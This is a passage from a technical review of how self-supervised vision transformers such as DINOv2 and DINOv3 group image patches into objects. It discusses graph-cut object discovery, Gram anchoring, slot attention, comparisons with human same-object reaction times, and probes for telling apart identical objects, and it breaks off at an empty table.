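This readout rests on the assumption that the summary token draws its information from the places where the objects are. That is plausible for a network trained mostly on photographs of one prominent thing, but the token is meant to summarize the image, and a table or a shadow can help with that too. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that summarizing dilutes the information about objects that the patches hold, and that this is why the maps often contain stray bright areas or miss an object.

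Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large DINOv2 models store information about the whole image in some patches whose own content is redundant. These patches appear as bright specks in the attention maps. Darcet and colleagues removed the specks by adding "registers", spare tokens in which the network can keep this information instead. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether the cleaner maps still show where the summary token gets its information. In the last layer, they let the summary token attend either only to the patches or only to the registers, and compared each output with the normal one.

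In the small and Base sizes, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly, but in the giant size, the registers alone came closer to it than the patches did. For one image with a tidy attention map, the output from the patches was practically unrelated to the normal output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009. Removing the registers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the giant model's summary token also carries forward information from earlier layers.

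Despite these results, an attention map can still highlight the right objects, and a researcher can measure how much it overlaps with their outlines. The results undermine a further inference people often draw from the map, that a large model's overall description of the scene is based on the highlighted objects.

### Graph cuts

Other researchers used the patches instead of the summary token. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOST, a method that treats the patches of an image as nodes in a graph and links two patches if the dot product of their key vectors is zero or more. The patch with the fewest links becomes the seed. LOST then adds other patches that have few links and resemble the seed. It marks every patch that on average resembles this set, and draws a box around the connected region that contains the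 seed.

LOST's box matched an annotated object in 61.9 per cent of images in PASCAL VOC 2007. Two boxes match if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. A box drawn from the summary token's attention in the same network matched in 45.8 per cent. This difference is better evidence for dilution than anything in the later paper by Rawlekar and colleagues, because that paper's main baseline already works from patches.

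LOST assumes that patches within an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less area than the background. The second assumption fails in the six-patch example, where the table fills only one patch. The table has three links (to the handle, the finger and itself), while every other patch has at least five. Because LOST takes whatever is most isolated to be the object, it would choose the table as its seed.

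Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, use the whole graph instead of growing a region from a seed. Their method, TokenCut, links two patches if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, normally 0.2, and looks for the best way to split the patches into two sets *P* and *Q*. The cost of a split is

Ncut(*P*, *Q*) = *c*/*d*(*P*) + *c*/*d*(*Q*),

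where *c* is the number of links that the split cuts and *d* adds up the links of all the patches in a set. (Pairs below the threshold keep a tiny weight, which hardly affects the sum.) Dividing by *d* makes it expensive to shave off a single well-connected patch. In the example, splitting the table from everything else costs 2/3 + 2/27, or 0.74, which is the cheapest split available. Splitting the held mug from everything else costs 7/16 + 7/14, or 0.94.

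Checking every split would take far too long for a real image, so TokenCut solves an easier problem. It gives each patch a number instead of a side, by solving

(**D** − **E**)**y** = λ**Dy**

for the second-smallest λ, where **E** is the table of links and **D** has each patch's total on its diagonal. It then divides the patches at the average of **y**, takes the side with the most extreme value to be the foreground, and keeps one connected region of it. The shortcut can change the answer. For the six patches it puts the handle and the finger on the table's side, at a cost of 0.80, and leaves the bodies of both mugs and the rim on the other.

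TokenCut raised the score on VOC 2007 to 68.8 per cent with the same small DINO network. The threshold made little difference there, and scores stayed between 67.4 and 68.8 for values from 0 to 0.3. The threshold matters more for other models. Similarities are distributed differently in each model, so for the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues searched for a suitable threshold for each one. They also used the output of the last layer instead of its keys, and report 61.1 for the small DINO, 55.6 for DINOv2 and 66.1 for DINOv3. Rawlekar and colleagues ran TokenCut on the keys and got 16.2 for DINOv2 and 26.0 for DINOv3.

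The two sets of experiments may also differ in other ways, such as model size. Still, a 40-point gap with the same model family, algorithm and photographs is larger than most differences between models. A low score from one readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks information about objects. The newest model also has no lead on this test when each model is used at its best published setting. It scores 66.1, below the 68.8 that Wang and colleagues got from the original DINO.

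Rawlekar and colleagues try to reduce the arbitrariness by choosing attention heads automatically. Their method, Object-DINO, averages the similarities of queries, keys and values for every head, sorts the heads into five clusters, and keeps the cluster with the most heads from the last layer. Using these heads raised DINOv3's score from 26.0 to 30.8, and 3.3 of the 4.8 points came from heads in earlier layers. But the method assumes that heads in the last layer are the ones that find objects, and the researchers still set the number of clusters.

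A more basic limit is that none of the three methods divides a scene into its separate objects. LOST and TokenCut return one object per image, and Object-DINO separates foreground from background without dividing the foreground. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TokenCut misses objects when several overlap and fails when one object partly hides another. Both problems occur in the photograph of the mugs. A good score on these tests therefore shows only that a model's similarities make one prominent thing stand out.

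### How DINOv3 keeps its similarities stable

The fall in TokenCut scores from DINO to DINOv2 suggests that training can improve a model overall without improving its grouping. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the fall partly to artifacts in DINOv2's patch embeddings, and they saw a related decline while training DINOv3. Classification of ImageNet photographs from the summary token kept improving, but classification of each part of an image from the patch embeddings improved only until about 200,000 training steps, then worsened and ended below its early level. Affinity maps were smooth and compact at 200,000 steps but contained many irrelevant patches by 600,000. The patch embeddings had also become more similar to the summary token, which suggests that they were losing information about their own parts of the image.

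Gram anchoring counters this by penalizing changes in the Gram matrix. Suppose the six-patch matrix above came from the earlier version of the model, and the similarity between handle and table has since drifted from 0.28 to 0.70. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.42², or about 0.35, to the loss, and training pushes the similarity back down. Rotating all the embeddings together would add nothing to the loss, because (**XR**)(**XR**)ᵀ = **XX**ᵀ for any rotation matrix **R**.

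Siméoni and colleagues switched the penalty on only after a million steps, and it repaired even badly degraded embeddings, with clear gains within 10,000 steps. They got a better target matrix by running the earlier model on the image at twice the resolution, then shrinking its map of embeddings to the normal size. On ADE20k, a test of labeling every pixel with one of 150 categories, the score rose from 50.3 without anchoring to 53.6 with it and 55.7 with the sharper target. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (88.2 against 88.0). A target from the millionth step worked worse because the similarities had decayed by then.

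Anchoring can only preserve a pattern that the earlier model had. If that model's embeddings mixed up the two mugs, the loss would train the later model to mix them up too, and ADE20k wouldn't reveal it because both mugs have the same label there. The smaller DINOv3 models, including the Base size that Adeli and colleagues tested, learned by imitating the large one and needed no anchoring in their main training. Adeli and colleagues then trained other networks to match DINOv3's Gram matrix, to see whether they would predict human judgments better.

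### Slots that compete for patches

The readouts so far test for a division into objects in models that have no component for making one. Researchers in object-centric learning build in such a component. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes the aim as models that divide a scene by themselves into separate representations, or "slots". The standard design comes from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020), which compares slots to object files because any slot can hold any kind of object.

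Slot Attention starts from a set of feature vectors, one for each location in the image, and works as follows.

1. The researcher chooses the number of slots, *K*. The network fills each slot with random numbers from a bell curve whose mean and spread it has learned.
2. Each location produces a key and a value, and each slot produces a query. The dot product of key and query, divided by the square root of their length in numbers, measures how well the location fits the slot.
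3. For each location, the network converts its *K* scores into weights that sum to one. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.
4. Each slot takes the average of all the values, weighted by its share of each location.
5. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old contents.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, normally three times in all.

The slots compete in step 3, where the attention weights for each patch sum to one across the slots. A slot can therefore gain weight on a patch only if other slots lose weight on it. In ordinary attention, the weights of each query sum to one across the image, so every slot could concentrate on the same mug. Random starting values matter because identical slots would receive identical updates and stay identical.

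When the network is trained without labels, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture with a mask, and the network blends the pictures into one image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original. This should lead each slot to store one coherent thing, if that is the most efficient way to rebuild a scene. The method worked well on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. On scenes with up to six objects, the agreement between the slots and the true objects, excluding the background, was 98.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

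The architecture of a network with slots makes it divide every scene, whatever it has learned. The number of slots helps determine which division it produces. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes of up to six objects and 11 for scenes of up to ten, which would leave one for the background. The photograph of the mugs has no single correct number of slots. With four, the network could give one each to the mugs, the hand and the table. With three, at least two of these would have to share a slot, and with ten, the network might give handles and fingers their own slots.

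In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) question whether the field still needs slots. Modern segmentation models can cut objects out of an image, and an ordinary vision model can then encode each one separately. The researchers report that this approach discovers objects in unfamiliar kinds of images better than slot-based methods do, works with large existing models and handles any number of objects. They conclude that the field has largely reached its goal of representing objects separately, but that it is less clear how much this helps with its wider aims, such as recognizing an object against a misleading background. In their tests of that problem, classifying the cut-out objects also worked better than using slots.

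This is a strong argument for an engineer who needs separate representations of two mugs. It is much weaker for someone asking whether a network would learn to treat a mug as an object without being shown its outline. The segmentation models learned from outlines drawn by people, or by earlier models that had learned from people, so their training data already contained the human division. Slots and patch similarities can still provide evidence on that question, because neither needs outlines during training.

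## Whether model groupings predict human same-object judgments

An annotator's outline shows whether a patch lies on an object, but not how hard that was to see. People take longer to judge whether two points lie on the same object for some pairs than for others. If a model groups a scene much as people do, its embeddings should reflect some of that difference. Adeli and colleagues tested this by timing people's same-or-different judgments and predicting the times from the embeddings of nine vision models.

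### The two-dot experiment

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection in which annotators have outlined the objects. In each photograph, one object covered the centre and a second object overlapped it. One dot was always at the centre. An algorithm found four positions for the other dot, two on the central object and two on a different object. On each object, one position was near the centre (about 3 degrees of visual angle away) and the other was far from it (about 6 degrees). The distances were the same whether the dots were on one object or two, so participants couldn't use distance to guess the answer.

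The 72 participants, all undergraduates, each saw a given photograph only once, in one of the four conditions, so about 18 people judged each of the 1,020 trials (255 photographs in four conditions). The dots appeared on an empty screen for a second before the photograph appeared behind them. Participants then pressed one button for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They had to keep their eyes on the central dot, and an eye tracker ended the trial if their gaze strayed by more than one degree, which happened in 7 per cent of trials. The reaction times therefore don't include glances from one dot to the other.

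Accuracy ranged only from 89 to 92 per cent across the four conditions, so reaction times were more informative. People were fastest when the dots lay close together on one object and slower when the dots were further apart on it. When the dots lay on two objects, distance made little difference.

The same-object advantage is an average, and the times overlap a good deal. With near dots, a randomly chosen "same" trial has a faster mean time than a randomly chosen "different" trial in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent with far dots. Times also varied within each condition. People took longer when an edge inside the object separated the dots, when the dots lay on parts with different textures, on a narrow part or close to the outline, and when the photograph contained several objects of the same kind.

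The experiment can't reveal a difference between what people and models treat as an object. It excluded ambiguous photographs, and participants heard a tone after every wrong answer. The main analysis also used only correct answers, though including the others changed little. Someone who sees a mug's handle as a separate object would have heard the tone when they answered that way, and would probably have adapted. The response times therefore measure how easily people find the division that COCO's annotators drew.

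### Attention that spreads from patch to patch

One explanation of the distance effect is that attention starts at the first dot and spreads through the object, reaching distant points later than near ones. Adeli and colleagues built a model of this in their 2023 paper, using data from the same 72 participants and 1,020 trials. In the model, attention starts on the patch under one dot and spreads step by step to patches with similar embeddings. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps attention takes to reach the other dot. Attention should spread quickly between two dots on a plain mug, but more slowly from a dot on the mug to one on the table, because it has to cross a boundary where the similarities are low.

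This model was not trained on human judgments or reaction times. Its predictions had correlations of 0.10 to 0.25 with people's reaction times, depending on which network supplied the embeddings. Self-supervised transformers did better than convolutional networks and a distance-based baseline. These correlations are weak, but the predictions use only embedding similarities.

On "different" trials, the model predicted an effect of distance that people didn't show. A process that has to travel to the second dot takes longer to reach a distant one, whether or not there is a boundary on the way. People may have another way of deciding that two dots lie on different objects, without attention first reaching the second dot.

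The 2026 paper adds a trained readout, newer networks such as DINOv3 and an experiment that altered the similarities, but it uses the same human data as the earlier paper. The two papers' agreement therefore doesn't count as a replication.

### From two embeddings to a reaction time

The readout in the 2026 paper concatenates the last-layer embeddings of the two patches under the dots, central patch first, and passes them through a small two-layer network. For most of the models, the input is 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers. The readout doesn't simulate any spreading, and its input leaves out the patches between the dots, although people slow down when an edge lies there. Any information about such an edge must already be in the two embeddings, through exchanges between patches in earlier layers.

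Adeli and colleagues trained this readout for two tasks. For the first, they trained it to answer "same" or "different" on about 30,000 dot pairs from other COCO photographs, then tested it on the experiment's 1,020 trials. With DINOv3's embeddings, it was right 91.9 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 90 per cent for the participants. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the readout had learned from thousands of annotated outlines, while the participants were under time pressure and judged the second dot using peripheral vision.

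In the second task, the readout learned to predict people's mean reaction times. The 1,020 trials were divided into ten parts, and the readout predicted each part after training on the other nine. DINOv3's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.348 with people's times, which compares only the order of the trials from fastest to slowest.

The human times are noisy because each mean comes from so few people, which limits how well any model can correlate with them. To estimate this limit, Adeli and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves, correlated the halves' mean times, and repeated the split 20 times. The average correlation, 0.42, was their noise ceiling. They compared the model with the same half-group means, so its correlation of 0.348 is comparable to the ceiling, and 0.348/0.42 gives a normalized score of 0.83. They interpret a score of 1 as perfect alignment with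 people, as far as the noise allows.

That reading is too generous. A model could do better than 0.42, for a reason that van Bree and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* Let *T* be the mean time that an unlimited number of participants would produce for a trial, and let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be the means from the two halves, each of which equals *T* plus its own independent noise. If *T* accounts for a share ρ of the variance in each half, then

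corr(*H*₁, *H*₂) = ρ, but corr(*T*, *H*₁) = √ρ.

Noise in both halves lowers the first correlation. A perfect model would predict *T* without noise, so it would reach a correlation of √0.42, or 0.65, and its normalized score would be 1.54. Dividing by 0.65 instead lowers DINOv3's normalized score from 0.83 to 0.54. Squaring 0.54 gives the share of the predictable variance that the model accounts for, about 29 per cent. (These formulas are exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.) Van Bree and colleagues found that this misreading is the most common interpretation of such ceilings in the literature.

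DINOv3's score of 0.83 is still respectable for a readout that uses only two patches. It means the model predicts the times of one half of the participants 83 per cent as well as the other half does. Each half had about nine people per trial, so by the standard formula for how averages become more reliable as people are added, the model does about as well as the mean of five participants.

Even the corrected score may be somewhat high. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed the same kind of calculation for brain recordings and found that split-half estimates put the ceiling too low when the repeated measurements are taken under varying conditions, particularly when they come from different people. They recommend reporting an interval in such cases, from the raw score to the corrected one, which for DINOv3 would be 0.35 to 0.54.

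The table gives the results for all nine models. The transformers are Base size, and ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network. The last column uses the corrected ceiling.

| Model | Training | Same-or-different accuracy | Raw correlation | Divided by 0.42 | Divided by √0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-supervised | 91.9% | 0.348 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| DINOv2 transformer | Self-supervised | 89.0% | 0.324 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
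| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Taught by a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.321 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| MAE transformer | Self-supervised | 80.7% | 0.313 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DINO transformer | Self-supervised | 76.5% | 0.298 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Transformer, larger ImageNet | Supervised | 72.2% | 0.247 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Transformer, standard ImageNet | Supervised | 70.6% | 0.249 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt, larger ImageNet | Supervised | 67.4% | 0.235 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
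| ConvNeXt, standard ImageNet | Supervised | 60.0% | 0.197 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Changing the ceiling doesn't change the models' order, because it divides every score by the same number. However, with 1,020 trials, a correlation of this size has a sampling error of about 0.03, so the order of the models in the middle is uncertain.

Adeli and colleagues conclude that the training task matters more than the architecture. MAE is a better test of this claim than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from far more images than the supervised models did. MAE has the same architecture as the supervised transformers and, like them, was not trained on a large dataset, but it scored 0.74 to their 0.59. Training on more data did not improve the supervised transformer's score.

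The paper also attributes the best results to DINO's training task, but the evidence for this is weaker. MAE did better than the original DINO at the same-or-different task and at predicting reaction times, although other experiments on grouping give conflicting results for masked autoencoders. DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ from the original DINO in the amount of training data and in having a second task that trains the patches directly, and either difference could explain their lead.

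### What the readout may have learned

The readout learned from human reaction times, so some of the agreement with people may come from the readout rather than the vision model. Adeli and colleagues partly address this with a simpler readout that can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The nine models ranked in the same order with this readout, so the ranking doesn't depend on a powerful readout finding patterns that are barely present in the embeddings.

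A different worry is that they describe dividing the trials, not the photographs, into ten parts. Each photograph supplies four trials, all with the same central patch. When the readout predicted one of these trials, it had nearly always trained on at least one of the others, which shared half of its input. If people are generally slow on a photograph because it is cluttered or dark, the readout could have learned to recognize the photograph and predict a slow time. Keeping all four trials of a photograph in the same part would remove this possibility.

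The readout might also only distinguish "same" trials from "different" ones and predict faster times for "same" trials. Adeli and colleagues checked this by computing the correlations within each condition.

| Condition | DINOv3 transformer | ConvNeXt, standard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, near | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Same object, far | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Different objects, near | 0.35 | 0.20 |
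| Different objects, far | 0.32 | 0.20 |

DINOv3 evidently captures differences in difficulty among trials with the same correct answer. (Its correlations here can exceed the overall 0.348 because they use mean response times from all participants, which are less noisy than means from half of them.) But the weakest of the nine models also predicts response times to a fair degree, especially when both dots lie on one object. Even a network that represents object boundaries poorly must therefore pick up some of what makes a trial hard, such as a change of texture between the dots.

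*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) gives a reason for caution about readouts of this kind. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze several vision networks and trained small readouts to predict people's judgments of how authentic AI-generated images looked. Several reached about 80 per cent of the noise ceiling. Yet one family, VGG, did so mainly by tracking image quality, which tends to go along with authenticity. The others generally disagreed about which regions of an image mattered, even when their predictions were equally good. Authenticity is vaguer than whether two dots lie on the same mug, but in both cases two networks can predict the same human judgments from different cues, and neither need use the cues that people use.

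The 2023 model is the best evidence against the worry about training, because it predicted some of the variation in human times without being trained on them. But its highest correlation was 0.25, so it supports a weaker claim than the trained readout does.

### Similarity within objects, and changing it

If the models predict human times because their embeddings separate objects, models with higher object-centricity scores should predict the times better. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.95, or 0.917 with the simpler readout.

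The sample is only nine models, and they are not independent. Three are versions of DINO, a fourth learned from one of them, and four are supervised. If object-centricity only separated the four supervised models from the other five, and the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would still average 0.75, because the supervised models have the four lowest scores for predicting reaction times. Anything else that distinguishes the two groups would produce a similar figure. The actual correlation of 0.95 is higher, but the difference depends on the order of a few models with similar scores.

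Adeli and colleagues therefore changed the similarities in a model and measured the effect. They further trained the last layer of each of the four supervised networks on ImageNet classification, adding a penalty like the one in Gram anchoring, but with the target Gram matrix taken from the DINOv3 transformer.

Accuracy on the same-or-different task rose by 8 to 18 percentage points in all four networks, and their object-centricity scores approached those of the self-supervised models. For the two transformers, the normalized score for reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70 (from 0.38 to 0.47 and 0.45 with the corrected ceiling), closing about half of the gap to DINOv3. The convolutional networks gained less. All four networks classified ImageNet photographs no better or worse than networks given the same extra training without the penalty, so the gains don't come from better recognition.

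As a control, the researchers trained the two transformers to match DINOv3's summary token instead of its Gram matrix. Neither score improved, with one staying at 0.59 and the other falling from 0.59 to 0.58. This fits Rawlekar and colleagues' argument that the summary token dilutes the patches' information about objects.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation across models because it compares each network with an altered version of itself. Training a supervised transformer to copy DINOv3's patch similarities made it better at predicting human times. Training it to match DINOv3's summary token, which describes the whole image, did not. However, this second condition is a little weak as a control. The last layer of a transformer computes the new summary token and the new patch embeddings in parallel, so neither feeds into the other. If the control also trained only the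 last layer, as the main experiment did, matching the summary token could change the patch embeddings only indirectly, through shared weights.

The choice of layer affects the comparison between supervised and self-supervised transformers. A supervised transformer's classifier uses the summary token, so training doesn't directly constrain the last layer's patch embeddings, which Adeli and colleagues tested. An earlier layer might predict human times better, and Gram distillation might help partly by constraining the last layer's patch embeddings directly. The lack of a direct constraint can't be the full explanation, because the original DINO also trains only its summary token and scored 0.71.

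Adeli and colleagues regard their result as independent support for Siméoni and colleagues' decision to preserve the Gram matrix when training DINOv3. The support is not entirely independent, because DINOv3 was the teacher, and DINOv2, which was trained without Gram anchoring, came second among the nine models. The choice of teacher also seems to matter. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares standard Gram anchoring with a version that takes its target from a DINO model. In a Base-size transformer, the DINO target made it much easier to match corresponding patches across two views of an image. In the Large size, it didn't do so consistently, and instead made the original appearance of patches easier to recover from the deep layers.

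Adeli and colleagues used only one teacher and Base-size networks. DINOv3's Gram matrix also reflects more than object grouping, since patches can be similar in texture, category or position. Repeating the distillation with a matrix built from annotators' outlines, in which two patches count as similar only if they lie on the same object, would show how much of the gain comes from object grouping alone.

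## Telling one individual from another of the same kind

Patches can have similar embeddings in a model because they look alike, show the same kind of thing, or belong to the same individual object. In most photographs, patches that match in one of these ways also match in the others, so a network can do well on a test of objects by matching appearance or kind. In the photograph of the two identical mugs, patches can match in appearance and kind but belong to different mugs.

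| Two patches | Same look | Same kind | Same individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle and rim of the left mug | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handle of the left mug and handle of the right mug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Body of the left mug and a table of the same colour | Yes | No | No |

The two handles are the decisive case because grouping patches by appearance or by kind would wrongly put them together. If the two handle patches match pixel for pixel, only their positions can separate them. Li and colleagues prove this for a transformer layer. Two patches with the same pixels and the same position vector would have the same embedding and so produce the same query, the same attention weights over the rest of the image, and the same output. But position alone isn't enough, since the left handle may be closer to the right mug than to the far rim of its own. To tell the mugs apart, a network has to combine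 a patch's position with information about which positions belong to the same mug.

### The binding problem

Brains face a similar difficulty. Different groups of neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion. If a brain registered only which features were present, it couldn't tell a red circle beside a blue square from a blue circle beside a red square. The binding problem is the question of how a brain, or any other system, represents which features belong together.

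People sometimes confuse one object with another of the same kind. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt (1982) studied "illusory conjunctions", in which somebody sees a feature of one object as belonging to another. People with Balint's syndrome, a neurological disorder, still perceive features but can't reliably bind them to the right objects. Treisman and Garry Gelade (1980) proposed that people normally avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time. As Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, people who have to judge an image very quickly fall back on processing everything in parallel, and often mix up similar objects as a result.

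A vision transformer always works in parallel. It is a feedforward network, so information passes through its layers once, without returning to an earlier one. Li and colleagues list several reasons cognitive scientists doubted that such a network could bind at all. Some argued that it has no mechanism for grouping features flexibly. Others pointed to its lack of recurrence, the feedback loops with which a brain can refine a first guess. Another objection was that a network of weighted connections can't process symbols, such as a tag for "this mug" that stays the same whatever the mug looks like.

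None of these objections is conclusive. Attention computes new weights between patches for every image, which gives a transformer some of the flexibility that the critics found missing. A 24-layer transformer can also refine a grouping 24 times, although it can't use more steps for a harder scene. Experiments are needed to determine whether training makes a network use these abilities for binding.

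### Probes for the same-object relation

Li and colleagues took patch embeddings from each layer of DINOv2-Large as it processed annotated photographs from ADE20K. They trained several kinds of probe to predict whether two patches lay on the same object from their embeddings, *x* and *y*. In the probes' formulas, σ turns any number into a probability, and the probe learns the weights *W* and the constant *b*.

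- Linear: σ(*Wx* + *Wy* + *b*). The probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores.
- Quadratic: σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*). The probe projects each embedding onto a shorter vector and takes the dot product of the two.
- Diagonal quadratic: σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*), where *W* is zero off its diagonal. Each number in *x* can interact only with the corresponding number in *y*.
- Pointwise: *p*ᵀ*q*, where *p* = softmax(*W*ₓ*x* + *b*) and *q* = softmax(*W*ₓ*y* + *b*). The probe first assigns each patch a probability of belonging to each kind, or to each individual object, and then compares the two assignments.

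A linear probe can't solve the problem of the mugs, whatever the embeddings contain. Take two patches on the left mug, *l*₁ and *l*₂, and two on the right, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Before σ is applied, the scores of the two "same" pairs, (*l*₁, *l*₂) and (*r*₁, *r*₂), add up to *W*(*l*₁ + *l*₂ + *r*₁ + *r*₂) + 2*b*. The scores of the "different" pairs (*l*₁, *r*₁) and (*l*₂, *r*₂) add up to the same number, so the probe can't score both "same" pairs above both "different" ones. A quadratic probe can, because it can multiply a number in one patch's embedding by the same number in the other's. If that number is 1 on the left mug and −1 on the right, the product is 1 for patches on the same mug and −1 for patches on different mugs.

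Always answering "different" is right for 72.6 per cent of pairs, because that share of patch pairs lies on different objects. A single threshold on the distance between the two embeddings reached 77.2 per cent. The quadratic probe reached 90.2 per cent, and from the middle layers onward it beat the linear, diagonal and pointwise probes. The table shows the quadratic probe's best result for each model, with depth running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

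| Model | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% | Share of baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

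Li and colleagues conclude from MAE's low score that binding is not a by-product of the architecture, and that networks acquire it through particular training tasks. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because DINOv2 received whole photographs at 518 pixels while CLIP takes smaller images. The researchers therefore cut each enlarged photograph into several crops for CLIP, and patches in different crops couldn't exchange information. MAE's result also seems to depend on the readout. It did worse than the supervised transformers here, but better than them in Adeli and colleagues' same-or-different task.

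The 90.2 per cent is also weak evidence that a probe can tell two identical mugs apart. Two patches on different objects usually show different kinds of thing, such as a car and a road, and a probe can reject those pairs by kind alone. The quadratic probe did beat the pointwise probe trained on kinds, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the embeddings hold more than kind. But its advantage could also have come from how alike the patches look or how close together they are, so a proper test needs pairs in which neither cue helps.

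### Three red cars and a boat

Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of a different make and a red boat, and plotted the quadratic probe's scores at successive layers. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, including the cars' bodywork and the boat's hull. Towards the middle, it increasingly linked each patch to the rest of its own car. In later layers, it linked all the red cars to one another.

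In a simpler image of two identical cars and a boat, scores for pairs with one patch on each car stayed near 0, as they should, until layer 12 of 24. They then rose, and by the last layer many were close to 1. The probe's overall accuracy peaked at layer 18, after the cars had begun to merge, so high accuracy on ordinary photographs can coincide with a growing failure to tell identical objects apart.

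Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate similar things and discards it once it is no longer needed. They found that at layer 21, a linear probe became markedly worse at recovering a patch's coordinates. But the merging starts well before that layer, so the loss of position can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues also placed four copies of one car in an image and subtracted the embedding of each patch on the first car from that of the matching patch on each of the others. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they take as a sign that the network gives each car its own tag. But all the patches on each copy are the same distance and direction from their matches on the first car, so the differences would also cluster if the embeddings only encoded position in a roughly linear way.

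### Comparing like with like

A few constructed images can't show how networks treat same-kind objects in general. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs. The probes correctly classified two objects as different less often when they were of the same kind than when they were of different kinds. The gap was 13.5 percentage points for DINOv2-Large and 12.5 for DINOv3-Large, and it hardly changed when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. Thresholding cosine similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so the trained probes relied on kind more than raw similarity does.

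Singal also found that the probe was less likely to link distant patches of one object than close ones. In an early layer of DINOv3, the probability of "same" fell from 0.74 for patches up to three steps apart on the grid to between 0.52 and 0.58 for patches 15 to 22 steps apart. The probe would therefore be less likely to link opposite sides of a mug that fills the photograph than those of a small one. Boundaries between parts had no such effect, since the probe linked a handle to its mug as often as it linked two patches elsewhere on the mug.

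Khalil Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, ran a stricter test without training a probe on pairs. They compared pairs of patches on one object with pairs on two objects of the same kind in the same photograph. They used equal numbers of both types of pair at every distance and direction between patches, so neither the kind of object nor the patches' relative position could help. The score is how often a same-object pair ranked above a different-object pair, with 0.5 as chance. On 1,414 COCO photographs, the cosine similarity of DINOv2-Base's patch embeddings scored only 0.565. The attention weights of a single head, chosen on a separate set of 102 images, scored 0.738.

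MAE did as well as any model on this test. Its best head scored 0.765, the same as DINOv3's, compared with 0.625 for a supervised transformer. MAE may therefore have done poorly with Li and colleagues' probe because it distinguishes individuals in a form that the probe doesn't pick up.

For each patch, Sabri and colleagues then averaged the positions these heads attend to, weighted by attention, and called the result the patch's "address". Patches on one object tend to have similar addresses even when they look different. Address similarity gave a score of 0.935 when comparing a head and torso on the same person with a head and torso on different people. When they pasted identical copies of a zebra onto a background, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address and left the other's almost unchanged.

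Attention separated the zebras at layer 10 of 12, whereas Li and colleagues' probe began to merge identical cars about halfway through a larger DINOv2. The findings are compatible. A head computes its queries and keys from the patch embeddings, so if its attention separates the zebras, the embeddings must still contain the difference between them. A probe trained mostly on pairs of different kinds gains little from using that difference, so its "same" scores for identical cars in later layers may reflect which features it learned to use.

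Sabri and colleagues also changed the head's behaviour directly. In 215 photographs that each showed several people, they chose a patch on one person and a patch on another. They then replaced the part of the first patch's query that selects a region of the image with the corresponding part of the second patch's query. The head's attention moved to the second person, while random changes of equal size had little effect. Later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit didn't change which individual the network as a whole associated with the patch.

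### Disrupting the signal

Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large depends on the same-object signal by disrupting that signal at layer 18. They used the probe's weights to isolate the "binding" part of each patch embedding and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then retrained a simple classifier to divide the photographs, once by kind and once by individual object, and measured how much the resulting regions overlapped with annotators' outlines. They also measured the loss on DINO's own training task, where lower is better.

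| Share of patches shuffled | Overlap, by kind | Overlap, by individual | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
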